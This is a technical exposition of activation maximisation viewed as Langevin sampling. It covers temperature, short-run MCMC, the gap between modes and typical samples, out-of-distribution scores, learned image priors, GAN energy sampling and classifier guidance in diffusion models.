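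Their own experiments agree with the theory on the effect of noise. With little noise, their samplers first produced a varied set of rough images and then converged to a small set of better ones. With more noise, the samplers moved slowly between different images, but the images were worse. For one model, exploring the modes took so long that they also tried pooling samples from its last ten saved versions. Nguyen and colleagues found that more noise often made images worse without necessarily speeding up mixing. More noise in their sampler raises the temperature of both the prior and the classifier, so the chain can also drift away from realistic images.

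At each training iteration, Grathwohl and colleagues restarted each chain with a probability of 5% and otherwise continued it, so a chain ran for about 400 steps on average. When they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, young chains almost always showed frogs and old ones almost always showed cars. This is a symptom of poor mixing, because in a converged sampler the picture would not depend on the chain's age.

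### Short runs as image generators

Activation maximisation typically starts from noise and stops after a limited number of steps, long before a sampler could converge. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied such runs in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a family of methods that sample by making many random moves in sequence.) They trained energy-based models using chains of 5 to 100 Langevin steps, each started from uniform noise, and treated the results as if they were fair samples. The chains didn't converge or move between modes, but after training, 100 steps were enough to turn noise into realistic faces.

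The researchers call such a chain a wrong sampler of a wrong model, and propose to keep the chain and discard the energy. Their trained models behaved as if they were very cold, so the Langevin noise made little difference and the final image depended mainly on the starting noise. They tested this in two ways:

- They blended two starting images gradually, keeping the variance constant, and ran the chain without its noise from each blend. The resulting faces changed smoothly from one to the other.
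- They took 1,000 face photographs that the model had not seen and searched for starting noise from which the chain would reproduce each one. The mean squared error per pixel was 0.027, against 0.034 for a variational autoencoder, a standard type of image generator.

A converged sampler would fail both tests, because it forgets where it started.

Models trained with fewer steps also learned steeper gradients. The average length of the gradient along a chain was 7.78 with 5 steps and 0.49 with 100. Steep gradients compensate for short chains, but they make each run more like gradient ascent. The images were also better with longer chains. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better matches, fell from 213 to 64. Part of this improvement may be due to the noise added to the training images, since the researchers used more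 of it when the chains were short. In a separate comparison at 100 steps, reducing that noise from 0.10 to 0.03 lowered the distance from 133 to 64.

Nijkamp and his co-authors explain the success of the short chains by how f is trained. If f is a weighted sum of fixed features, training adjusts the weights until each feature has the same average over the chain's images as over the data. The chain's images can meet this condition even when the density exp(f(x)) doesn't. This explanation applies only if the same short chain was used in training. A standard classifier was never trained on images produced by gradient ascent on it, so there is no reason to expect its short runs to match the data's average for any feature.

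Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* that running the chains for longer produced oversaturated images, with much lower energy than real photographs, in the earlier models they examined, including Du and Mordatch's. They also started long runs from photographs of flowers, using the accept–reject step. The flowers turned into oversaturated patterns under a model trained with 100 steps from noise, but stayed realistic under one trained with 500 steps and chains that carried over from one training iteration to the next.

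Since these runs included the accept–reject step, discretisation error can't explain the oversaturation. The energy itself favours oversaturated images, and the short runs look good because they stop before reaching them. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the balance between the gradient and the noise. If the gradient is too large relative to the noise, the sampler behaves like gradient descent on the energy, and if it is too small, the image drifts at random.

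### What optimiser tricks change

Activation maximisation usually changes the update in other ways besides adding noise. Some changes affect only the speed of the search, while others alter the density or the final image.

A researcher can make a linear change of coordinates by writing the image as x = A·u, where A is an invertible matrix, and following the gradient with respect to u instead of the pixels. In Fourier scaling, u lists the strengths of wave patterns in the image, and A shrinks the fine patterns relative to the coarse ones. A gradient step in u changes the image by η·AAᵀ·∇f(x). This is zero exactly where ∇f(x) is zero, so the peaks stay the same. If the noise is also added to u, the density over images stays the same too, because a linear map multiplies all densities by the same constant.

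However, the speeds can differ greatly. If A shrinks a fine pattern by a factor of 100, the gradient moves that pattern 10,000 times more slowly. A short run barely changes it and produces a smoother image, even though the target is the same. When there are several peaks, the run may also climb a different one. If a researcher scales only the gradient and adds ordinary noise to the pixels, the fine pattern's temperature becomes 10,000 times that of an unscaled pattern.

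Nonlinear changes of coordinates alter the density. For example, a sigmoid can keep each pixel between 0 and 1, with x = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Sampling u from exp(f(x)) then multiplies the density of x by 1/[x(1 − x)] for every pixel. This factor grows so quickly near 0 and 1 that the total mass is infinite, and the pixels drift towards black and white. Adding log[x(1 − x)] to the objective for each pixel corrects this.

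With momentum, each update adds a fraction γ of the previous step to the current one. A single gradient then moves the image by η/(1 − γ) times its value in total, which is ten times as far for γ = 0.9. If the momentum also accumulates the noise, the noise grows by the same factor, and the temperature becomes s²/[2η(1 − γ)], ten times higher. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm has this form, so its temperature with momentum is βσ²/[2(1 − γ)]. If the noise is added to the image outside the momentum term, only the gradient's effect grows, and the temperature is ten times lower. Either arrangement can have the right target if the noise is adjusted. Without noise, momentum leaves the peaks in place but can carry the image past a small one.

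**Jitter** means shifting the image by a few random pixels before computing each gradient, then shifting the gradient back. On average, the update follows the gradient of f averaged over the shifts. The search therefore tends toward images that still excite the unit after a small shift, and patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid lose their advantage. The random shifts also add noise to the update, but this noise is proportional to the step size, so its effect on the temperature vanishes for small steps.

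Nguyen and colleagues count jitter among the priors that have no explicit formula p(x). The objective averaged over jitter does define a density, but that density can't be written as the original exp(f(x)) times a fixed prior over images. The factor multiplying exp(f(x)) is the exponential of the averaged f minus the original f, so it changes with the network.

Jiang and colleagues rescale some gradients to a standard length because their sizes differ so much. A rescaled gradient does not shrink near a peak, so with a constant step size the image keeps jumping around the top. Rescaling also makes the effective temperature T vary from place to place, because T depends on the size of the gradient relative to the noise.

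**Early stopping.** For a linear logit w·x, N steps of gradient ascent of size η from a blank image give ηNw. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the same logit has its peak at σ²w. Stopping after 200 steps of size 0.01 gives the same image as running to convergence with a prior of variance 2. This equality is exact only for a linear logit, but more generally a short run stays close to its starting point in directions where the gradient is weak. Du and Mordatch observed that as sampling continued, much of the background disappeared and a single central object remained, and that very long runs gave more saturated colours.

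Jiang and colleagues also display the average of successive samples, using a window of 200 frames for their ImageNet pictures. This removes noise, but an average of samples needn't resemble any of them. In the example with two wells, the average over a long run is 0, the top of the barrier, where a sampler at low temperature almost never goes.

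## How the highest-scoring image differs from a typical sample

Even when a Langevin sampler has the right amount of noise and has converged, its images can look nothing like the image that gradient ascent finds on the same density. Gradient ascent moves towards a mode, a point where the density is higher than anywhere nearby. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the mode is a very unusual point, and random draws may almost never land near it.

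### A linear unit in 3,072 dimensions

In this example, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The weights have norm ‖w‖ = 5, and the reference distribution is white noise with standard deviation 1. Completing the square, as for one region of a ReLU network, gives a log-density of −½‖x − w‖² plus a constant, so the density is a normal distribution centred on w, with variance 1 in every pixel value. Its mode is w, and gradient ascent with small steps converges to w from any starting image. A sample is w + z, where z is white noise. In the table, ± marks one standard deviation.

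| | Mode, w | Sample, w + z | White noise alone, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 5 | about 55.7 | about 55.4 |
| Activation w·x | 25 | 25 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| Log-density relative to the mode | 0 | −1,536 ± 39 | −1,549 ± 40 |

The density at the mode is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at an average sample. A typical weight has size 5/√3072, or about 0.09, and the noise in each pixel value has size 1, so the noise in a sample is about eleven times larger than the pattern, and the sample looks like static. The unit still responds to the pattern because w·x sums thousands of small contributions from it. About half of all samples excite the unit more than the mode does, so the mode's high density comes from its small norm.

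Samples fall far from the mode because there is so little volume near it. The surface area of a sphere of radius r around w grows as r³⁰⁷¹. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 lowers the density by a factor of 4.5 but multiplies the area by about 10⁹²⁴. The two effects balance at a radius of about 55.4, and samples' distances from w vary around that value by only about 0.7. Fewer than one sample in 100 trillion falls within 50 of the mode. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same effect with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density even though no sample looks like it.

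Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. In d dimensions, an image x belongs to it if

| −(1/d)·log p(x) − h | ≤ δ

where h is the average of −(1/d)·log p over samples and δ is a small tolerance. For a Gaussian with variance 1, h is about 1.419. The samples in the example give 1.419 ± 0.013, while the mode gives 0.919, which is 39 standard deviations away.

An image can pass this test and still be atypical. The image 12.1·w is as far from w as an average sample is, so it has the same log-density, but its activation is about 302, which is 55 standard deviations above the mean. White noise also nearly always passes, although its activation is usually far too low. An appendix to *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models, therefore describes a typical sample as one for which a collection of statistics, not just the likelihood, are all close to their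 expected values.

### What the mode and the samples are good for

The mode is a misleading guide to what inputs drawn from the density usually look like. Its norm is less than a tenth of a sample's, and it lacks the noise that makes up nearly all of a sample.

The mode shows what the unit responds to much better than a typical sample does. Changing the image in a direction perpendicular to w doesn't change the activation, so 3,071 of a sample's 3,072 dimensions carry information about the reference distribution but none about the unit. In the mode, all of these dimensions are zero. Erhan and colleagues note that the maximising image for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter, which is its weights displayed as an image.

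Averaging the samples recovers the same information, because their average converges to w. The noise in the average of N samples shrinks as 1/√N. Averaging about 123 samples reduces the noise to the size of the weights, and averaging about 12,300 reduces it to a tenth of that. The samples lack the tight clustering that Erhan and colleagues' argument required, but their average still converges to the mode because the density is symmetric around w.

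The example also helps to explain why their samples from a deep belief network looked like whole digits while the maximising images looked like parts of digits. The chosen unit determines only some features of a sample. In the linear example, the reference distribution determines the rest, which looks like static. In a deep belief network, the other units determine the rest, and they complete the digit.

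Most published samplers run at effective temperatures so low that this contrast disappears. At a temperature of 0.00005, the noise in the linear example would have a standard deviation of 0.007 per pixel value, so w would be clearly visible.

### Peaks with almost no probability

When the unit is linear and the reference is Gaussian, the distribution has a single peak and the samples surround it evenly. A non-linear unit can have many peaks, and the height of a peak is a poor indicator of how much probability lies around it.

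Suppose a density in 3,072 dimensions has two Gaussian peaks of equal height, one 1% narrower than the other in every dimension. The narrower peak contains about 26 trillion times less probability. If it were instead 10% narrower and 10¹⁰⁰ times higher, it would still contain less than 10⁻⁴⁰ of the broad peak's probability. Gradient ascent may well stop at the narrow peak, and one couldn't tell from the resulting image that a sampler would almost never go there.

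Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) also point out, in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, that a common kind of image can have a far lower density than a rare one. If the images of one kind are spread evenly over a region, their density is the frequency of that kind divided by the volume of the region. In high dimensions, the volumes differ so much that the frequencies hardly matter.

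In a ReLU network with a Gaussian reference, the density is made of Gaussian pieces of equal width, each confined to the region where one set of ReLUs is active. Suppose there are 3,072 pixel values, the standard deviation is 1, and one such region contains a peak and lies entirely within a distance of 50 from it. The region then holds less than one part in 100 trillion of the full Gaussian around that peak. Nearly all samples from the network's density would come from other regions, where the unit has a different gradient. The second advantage of the mode, that it shows what the unit responds to, then holds only near the mode. A linear unit doesn't have this problem because its gradient is the same everywhere.

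### How varied the maximising images are

In simple cases, gradient ascent from different random images can find all of a unit's peaks. One example is a unit with activation max(w₁·x, w₂·x), where the patterns w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have norms 5 and 6. With the white-noise reference, the density has a peak at each pattern, and the second peak holds about 245 times as much probability as the first. Gradient ascent from white noise goes to whichever pattern is stronger in the starting image, so each pattern turns up in half of the runs. As with the two wells, the runs find both patterns but don't show how probable each one is.

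Real units have mostly shown less variety. When Erhan and colleagues' nine starting points led to the same picture, the final activations were also similar. They thought that either they had been consistently lucky or the activation of such a unit tends to have one dominant peak.

A third possibility is that the starts were too similar. Images of random pixels nearly all have the same norm and lack structure, so they may all lead to one peak even if others exist. There is some evidence for this in larger networks. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a unit in an ImageNet classifier that responds to both human and lion faces, but reports that runs from different random images often converge to similar results. The remedies it lists include sorting the training photographs into clusters and starting from the average image of each cluster, switching off some of the network's pathways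 while computing the gradient, rewarding distance from an earlier result, and maximising two units together, such as "bird" and "apron". According to the survey, these methods have had limited success. To push two images apart, for example, a researcher must first decide how far apart they should be and how to measure that distance.

The most direct comparison concerns the cardoon, a thistle-like plant that is one of the ImageNet classes. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues show four sets of pictures side by side:

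- the nine training photographs that most excite the cardoon unit
- images from their earlier noise-free method, which searches the inputs of an image-generating network
- random training photographs of cardoons
- images from their new method

The earlier method nearly always produced a close-up of a single plant against a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles. These images closely matched the nine top photographs in type and variety, while the random photographs varied much more. Both the search and the top-nine list select for extreme activation, so it makes sense that their images resemble each other and not the class as a whole. Neither set can establish that the network recognises cardoons only in close-up, though someone who looked only at these two sets might conclude that it does.

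The images from the new method came closer to the variety of the random photographs. Nguyen and colleagues made them with the "noiseless" version of their sampler, so the improvement more likely comes from their other changes, chiefly a better-trained model of which images are realistic. The comparison is good evidence that plain ascent collapses to a few images. Nguyen and colleagues say that methods without a noise term sacrifice diversity, but the comparison doesn't show that adding noise would prevent the collapse.

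### The most probable images in models of photographs

The linear example used white noise as its reference, but photographs are very different from white noise. The same gap between mode and sample might appear in models trained on photographs, and several groups have looked for the highest-density images in such models.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Each step of the standard random sampler follows the score and adds a little fresh noise. The researchers ran this sampler up to a chosen point and then left out the fresh noise for the remaining steps, the same change that turns Langevin sampling into gradient ascent. For Gaussian data, this leads almost exactly to the most probable image given the partly denoised one. There is no such guarantee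 for photographs, so they compared the densities of their results on CIFAR-10 with those of 512 ordinary completions at various noise levels, and none of the ordinary completions had a higher density.

The high-density images were unrealistic. When the researchers dropped the noise early, they got blank images. Dropping it somewhat later gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training photographs included no cartoons, and dropping it near the end gave blurry pictures. In a separate test, blurring photographs of faces always raised their density, and stronger blurring raised it more. The model's log-density also had a 97% correlation with how well an image compresses. But six of the seven groups of images in that comparison were blurred, which may explain part of the correlation. A later paper, *Devil is in the Details* (2025), uses the link between density and detail to make images more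 or less detailed, by rescaling the score during generation.

Guth and colleagues trained a model that gives the log-density of a 64 × 64 greyscale image directly. Photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds had high density, heavily textured ones had low density, and reducing the contrast of an image raised its density. They also ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the log-density from ten starting images. This raised the density of five of them, in one case by a factor of about 10³⁴⁰⁰, and generally made them smoother, with some visible artefacts. It did not raise the density of the other five, which were already the most probable.

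Densities varied far more among the photographs than in the Gaussian example. The highest density among the 50,000 test images was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. For the same number of white-noise images of that size, the ratio would be roughly 10¹⁷⁰. The low-density photographs appear in the data only because so many possible images are like them. Photographs therefore have no single typical log-density, and a thin shell around a mode doesn't describe them well.

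Guth and colleagues can't prove that their training method recovers the true density, especially for images unlike the training data. But two networks they trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical values, which rules out much of the random error, though not a bias that both networks share. There is less reason to think that a classifier's implied density matches the true one, because standard training never fits it to photographs.

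### Detecting atypical images

The gap between density and probability first attracted wide attention when engineers wanted to use generative models to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which they assumed would have low density. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two cases where this assumption failed. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generated a house number. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated either.

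They proposed flagging a batch of images if its average log-density is too far from the training average in either direction. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) observes that the idea had not yet worked in general for single images. The wide range of log-densities that Guth and colleagues found among ordinary photographs suggests one reason, which is that a single image's log-density is weak evidence of whether it comes from the training distribution.

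Grathwohl and colleagues tried the gradient instead. They reasoned that if a point has high density but lies outside the typical set, the density must change rapidly around it, so the gradient of the log-density should be large. Their score for an image is

s(x) = −‖∇ log p(x)‖

and a low score marks the image as unfamiliar. They tested it on models trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the probability that a CIFAR-10 image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

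| Model and score | House numbers | Blends of CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues, log-density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Du and Mordatch, log-density | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Du and Mordatch, gradient norm | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

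The gradient norm beat the log-density on all four datasets for the paper's own model, but on only two for Du and Mordatch's model. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that the gradient norm greatly outperforms the likelihood for both models. An ordinary classifier's confidence did better than the gradient norm on house numbers and CIFAR-100. The gradient norm was also unreliable for Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly. Using it instead of the log-density raised the figure for house numbers from 0.05 to 0.95, but lowered the figure for blended images from 0.51 to 0.27.

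The reasoning behind the score also fails at the peak of the density, the point that matters most for activation maximisation, because the gradient is zero at any smooth peak, however atypical the peak is. In the linear example, the gradient of the log-density is w − x, so its norm is the distance from the mode, which is 0 at the mode and about 55.4 for a sample. The mode is therefore the most familiar image according to the score. The density isn't steep around the mode either, since moving a distance of 1 in any direction lowers it by a factor of only 1.6. To detect that the result of a converged ascent is atypical, a test would have to compare the gradient norm with its usual value for samples and flag images whose norm is too small or too large.

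## Image priors as part of the sampled density

Researchers usually bias activation maximisation towards natural-looking images so that it produces recognisable pictures. In the sampling view, this bias is a prior, a density p(x) over images that multiplies the density from the network. The prior changes which images the sampler draws, and therefore what we can infer from them about a unit.

### The three-term update

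Nguyen and colleagues build their sampler from a model of images, p(x), and a model of the class given an image, p(c | x). Bayes' rule combines them into the density of images within a class:

p(x | c) = p(x)·p(c | x) / p(c)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

A Langevin step with this score, and with separate multipliers for the two gradients, is

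x' = x + η₁·∇ log p(x) + η₂·∇ log p(c | x) + s·z

The first gradient makes the image more like an ordinary image of any class. The second increases the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, and the noise lets the search explore different images. The class stays fixed because a label, unlike a pixel, can't change in small steps.

Because the terms are added together, a researcher can replace one and keep the others. Nguyen and colleagues switched to a scene classifier and generated pictures of alleys and hotel rooms, although they had trained their image generator only on ImageNet. To fill in a missing square of a photograph, they added another term that penalised differences from the pixels around the gap.

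### Older regularisers as priors

Plain gradient ascent sets (η₁, η₂, s) to (0, 1, 0). In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported images that people can't recognise but that deep networks classify with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such images to the lack of a prior term, which amounts to a uniform prior.

With a flat prior, static would dominate p(x | c) even if the classifier were perfect. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes gives "bell pepper" a probability of 0.99 for photographs of bell peppers and 0.001 for static, which is reasonable because static contains no evidence for any class. Photographs of bell peppers would have to fill about a thousandth of the space of images to match the total probability of static, and they fill a vastly smaller share. Gradient ascent finds images with high confidence, but its objective doesn't favour a photograph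 over static to which the classifier assigns the same probability.

The simplest remedy, L2 decay, shrinks the image a little at each step:

x' = (1 − λ)·x + η₂·∇ log p(c | x)

Like Simonyan's penalty, this decay acts as a Gaussian prior, with variance η₂/λ. Halving the step size without changing the decay therefore halves the variance of the prior. Blurring the image slightly at each step, as Yosinski and colleagues did, also acts as a Gaussian prior if the blur is symmetric. This prior penalises fine patterns more than coarse ones.

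Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Subtracting λ times this sum from the objective amounts to using the prior exp(−λ·TV(x)). For example, a 32 × 32 image with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1) has the same norm as a black-and-white checkerboard of that size, so L2 decay can't distinguish them. But their total variations are 32 and 1,984, so with λ = 0.1 the prior gives the first image about 10⁸⁵ times the density of the checkerboard. The penalty also smooths out real textures such as fur.

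Jitter has no such formula. Researchers still combine these older tools. For example, *SALVE* (2025), a paper on editing the internal features of networks, visualises features with L2 and total-variation penalties and random image transformations.

### A prior learned by removing noise

Hand-made priors capture only simple facts about photographs, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A learned prior can capture much more, and the sampler needs only its score, which a denoising autoencoder can supply. This autoencoder is a network R trained to recover a clean image from a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

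If the training penalises squared errors, the best possible R returns the average of all the clean images u that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by their probabilities. The density of noisy images is

p_σ(x) = ∫ p(u)·N(x; u, σ²) du

where N(x; u, σ²) is the normal density with mean u and variance σ² in each pixel. Differentiating N with respect to x multiplies it by (u − x)/σ². Dividing the resulting integral by p_σ(x) turns it into an average over the possible clean images, so

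∇ log p_σ(x) = (R(x) − x)/σ²

The denoiser's correction, divided by the noise variance, is therefore the score of the noisy images. It approaches the score of the clean images as σ goes to zero. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Alain and Bengio for this limit.

We can check this with a single pixel whose clean values are standard normal. For σ = 0.5, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8, so the formula gives (0.8x − x)/0.25 = −0.8x. The noisy values have variance 1.25, so their score is also −x/1.25 = −0.8x. The score of the clean values is −x, so a sampler using this prior would produce values slightly too spread out.

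### From pixels to a generator's codes

Nguyen and colleagues first tried a denoising autoencoder on pixels, trained with noise of standard deviation 25.6. The images became blurry as the chain ran, and hundreds of steps changed them only slightly. The weight on the denoising term may explain the blur. They multiplied R(x) − x by 1, so each update replaced the image with its denoised version before adding the class gradient and new noise. The denoised version is blurry because a denoiser returns an average of possible images.

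Searching for a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers that a generator network G turns into an image, was more successful. The codes are features from an upper layer of AlexNet, and G learned to reconstruct photographs from them. G's training was partly adversarial, meaning that a second network learned to distinguish G's images from real ones while G learned to produce images that the second network would classify as real. Without the adversarial training, the images were blurrier.

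Their 2016 method, which produced the repetitive cardoon close-ups, used gradient ascent on the codes h to increase the class output, with L2 decay on h acting as a Gaussian prior. Adding a separately trained denoising autoencoder for the codes made the chain move faster than in pixel space, but the images were no better or more varied than those from the 2016 method. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder modelled the codes poorly.

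They then built the denoiser from networks they already had. G turns a code h into an image, and AlexNet turns the image back into a code, so the two networks together reconstruct h. They retrained G with noise added to the codes, the images and an intermediate layer. The resulting sampler produced better images than any earlier version and moved between different images much faster.

The best images, however, came from a "noiseless" version, for which they trained G without added noise and used sampling noise of only 10⁻¹⁷. It moved slightly more slowly than the noisy version but still much faster than the 2016 method. When they set η₁, the weight on the prior term, to zero, a chain for the class "planetarium" did not move to new images. With a small η₁ it went from one planetarium to another, and with a large η₁ it drifted to generic images of other things.

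These results are good evidence for the prior, but they undermine the claim that the images are samples. The formula for the score applies only to an autoencoder trained with noise. A perfect autoencoder trained without noise would return h itself and supply no prior. Nguyen and colleagues found that the actual autoencoder instead largely removes moderate noise from a code. But its correction R(h) − h needn't be the gradient of any function, so there may be no density that the update climbs. Such a correction can also keep a code moving indefinitely without random noise, which might explain why the chain keeps moving.

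The supplement compares the noiseless version with real photographs and with AC-GAN, another generator of the time. Inception accuracy is the share of images that a separate ImageNet classifier assigns to the intended class. The last column gives the number of classes, out of 1,000, whose images are more varied than those of ImageNet's least varied class.

| Images | Pixels | Inception accuracy | Similarity within a class (lower is more varied) | Sufficiently varied classes |
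|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 |
| The same, reduced in size | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not reported | 847 |

The sampler's images are far more recognisable than AC-GAN's but less varied at equal size, and they fall well short of real photographs on every measure. The accuracy figure may overstate the method's performance, since a search that raises one classifier's confidence can also raise the confidence of another classifier trained on the same photographs. The supplement has no such figures for the other versions, so the ranking of the versions is based on how their images looked to the researchers.

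### How a generator changes the density

A generator restricts the search much more than an added penalty does. An image of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values, while a code h has only 4,096. The images that G can produce therefore have zero volume in image space, and the search can't leave them, however high the activation is elsewhere. A small gradient step in h changes the image by η·JJᵀ·∇f(x), where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. Multiplying by JJᵀ removes any part of the gradient that points towards static the generator can't produce.

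The generator G also changes the density within the set of images it can produce. If the sampler adds log p(c | G(h)) to the code's log density, log p(h), the images follow a density proportional to p_G(x)·p(c | x), where p_G is the distribution of images that G produces from codes drawn from p(h). In general, p_G(x) differs from p(h). Where a small change in the code changes the image a lot, G spreads the same probability over more images, so each has a lower density.

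Suppose the code h is a single standard normal number and the generator outputs one pixel, x = exp(h). The most probable code is 0, which gives x = 1. But the density of x peaks at about 0.37, because the generator squeezes the codes below zero into the range from 0 to 1. Noise-free ascent on the code and on the pixel would therefore produce different images from the same distribution. Even if a researcher puts no prior on the codes, the generator's stretching and squeezing act as a prior on the images.

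Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, show how to sample codes so that the images have a chosen density. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator and a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The logit d(x) of a perfect discriminator is the logarithm of the density of real images divided by p_G(x). Multiplying p_G(x) by exp(d(x)) therefore corrects the generator's errors, the same reweighting as in Tu's method. The energy of a code z with prior p₀(z) is

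E(z) = −log p₀(z) − d(G(z))

The proof that this works uses rejection sampling. Suppose we draw codes z from p₀ and keep each one with probability proportional to exp(d(G(z))). The codes we keep have density proportional to p₀(z)·exp(d(G(z))). Keeping a code also keeps its image x = G(z), so the images we keep have density proportional to p_G(x)·exp(d(x)). p_G already accounts for any stretching by the generator, so the sampler never needs to compute that stretching.

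On CIFAR-10, running 1,000 Langevin steps on a GAN's codes raised its Inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, from 8.22 to 9.09. The Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 21.7 to 15.4. Che and colleagues used an initial step size of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, which is the amount of noise that Langevin sampling requires in their algorithm. Langevin sampling with the correct amount of noise can therefore produce good images, at least in the code space of a GAN.

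They also compare their sampler with discriminator optimal transport, an earlier method that, much like activation maximisation, takes gradient steps without noise on the code to raise the discriminator's output. On ImageNet, it raised one GAN's Inception score from 36.2 to 37.3, while the Langevin sampler raised another GAN's from 36.8 to 40.2. The comparison is rough because the GANs differ.

The theorem assumes that the generator can produce every kind of image in the data. If it never produces giraffes, for example, reweighting cannot add them. Che and colleagues partly address this limitation by adding Gaussian noise to the generator's output and sampling that noise along with the code, which lets the chain correct images that are slightly wrong.

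### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models use the denoising formula at every noise level as they turn pure noise into an image. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process towards a class by adding a classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's score, a technique called classifier guidance. The resulting update has the same three terms as that of Nguyen and colleagues: a prior gradient, a class gradient and noise.

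Multiplying the class gradient by a guidance strength g is the same as raising the class probability to a power:

∇ log p(x) + g·∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log [p(x)·p(c | x)^g]

If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, guidance weights the first 1.8 times as heavily as the second at g = 1 and about 357 times as heavily at g = 10. Strong guidance therefore concentrates the samples on images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Dhariwal and Nichol found that increasing the gradient scale trades diversity for fidelity, as one would expect from the exponent.

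The same calculation applies to the samplers of Nguyen and colleagues, where the exponent η₂/η₁ is about 150 for the pixel version and 100,000 for the version with a separately trained prior on codes. At 100,000, raising the class probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 multiplies the density by about 8,100. The images still looked realistic, so most of the realism must have come from the generator rather than the weak prior on its codes.

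In a diffusion model, the exponent g is exact only for the final, clean image. Before that, the sampler needs gradients for noisy images, which an ordinary classifier was not trained on. An ideal classifier trained on noisy images would return the average of p(c | x₀) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced the noisy one. This is correct for g = 1, but for any other g the sampler needs the average of p(c | x₀)^g, whereas guidance raises the average of p(c | x₀) to the power g.

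The average of the g-th powers can differ greatly from the g-th power of the average. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clean image with a class probability of 1 or from one with 0.1. For g = 10, the average of the tenth powers is about 0.5, while the tenth power of the average is about 0.0025. The guided sampler therefore gives such ambiguous noisy images about 200 times too little weight, and its final images don't exactly follow p(x)·p(c | x)^g even if both networks are perfect.

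Guidance can also exploit a classifier's mistakes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that it can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. The paper replaces the classifier's gradient with a combination of scores from two diffusion models, one conditioned on the class and one not, and still obtains very realistic images. This method can't be used to study a classifier, since it doesn't involve one. Because it produces realistic images without a classifier, the realism of a guided image is not evidence that the classifier has learned the class.

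### Diffusion priors for individual units

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to hidden features of DINOv3, a network that computes general-purpose features of photographs. Zhou and colleagues first trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a feature with activation a(x), they aim to sample from the density given earlier for hidden units, exp(a(x)/T)·p(x) / Z, with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p(x) instead of white noise. They justify this density by a property that Wu and colleagues described for fixed features, namely that it is the closest to p(x) of all distributions with the same average activation.

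Each step of their sampler works as follows:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the current noisy image.
2. Backpropagation through both networks computes how the feature's activation on that estimate changes with the noisy image.
3. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step, including fresh noise, and adds a multiple of this gradient.

The second step is an approximation. The exact correction depends on the average of exp(a(x₀)/T) over the possible clean images, but the sampler computes the activation of a single averaged image. If a noisy image could turn into either a dog or a car, the averaged image is a blend of the two, and a dog feature may not respond to it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the exact correction is generally intractable. One could train a network to predict it, but each of the thousands of features would need its own network.

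They also set the feature's gradient to zero whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. This is equivalent to replacing a(x) with the smaller of a(x) and the cap, so differences in activation above the cap no longer affect the sampler.

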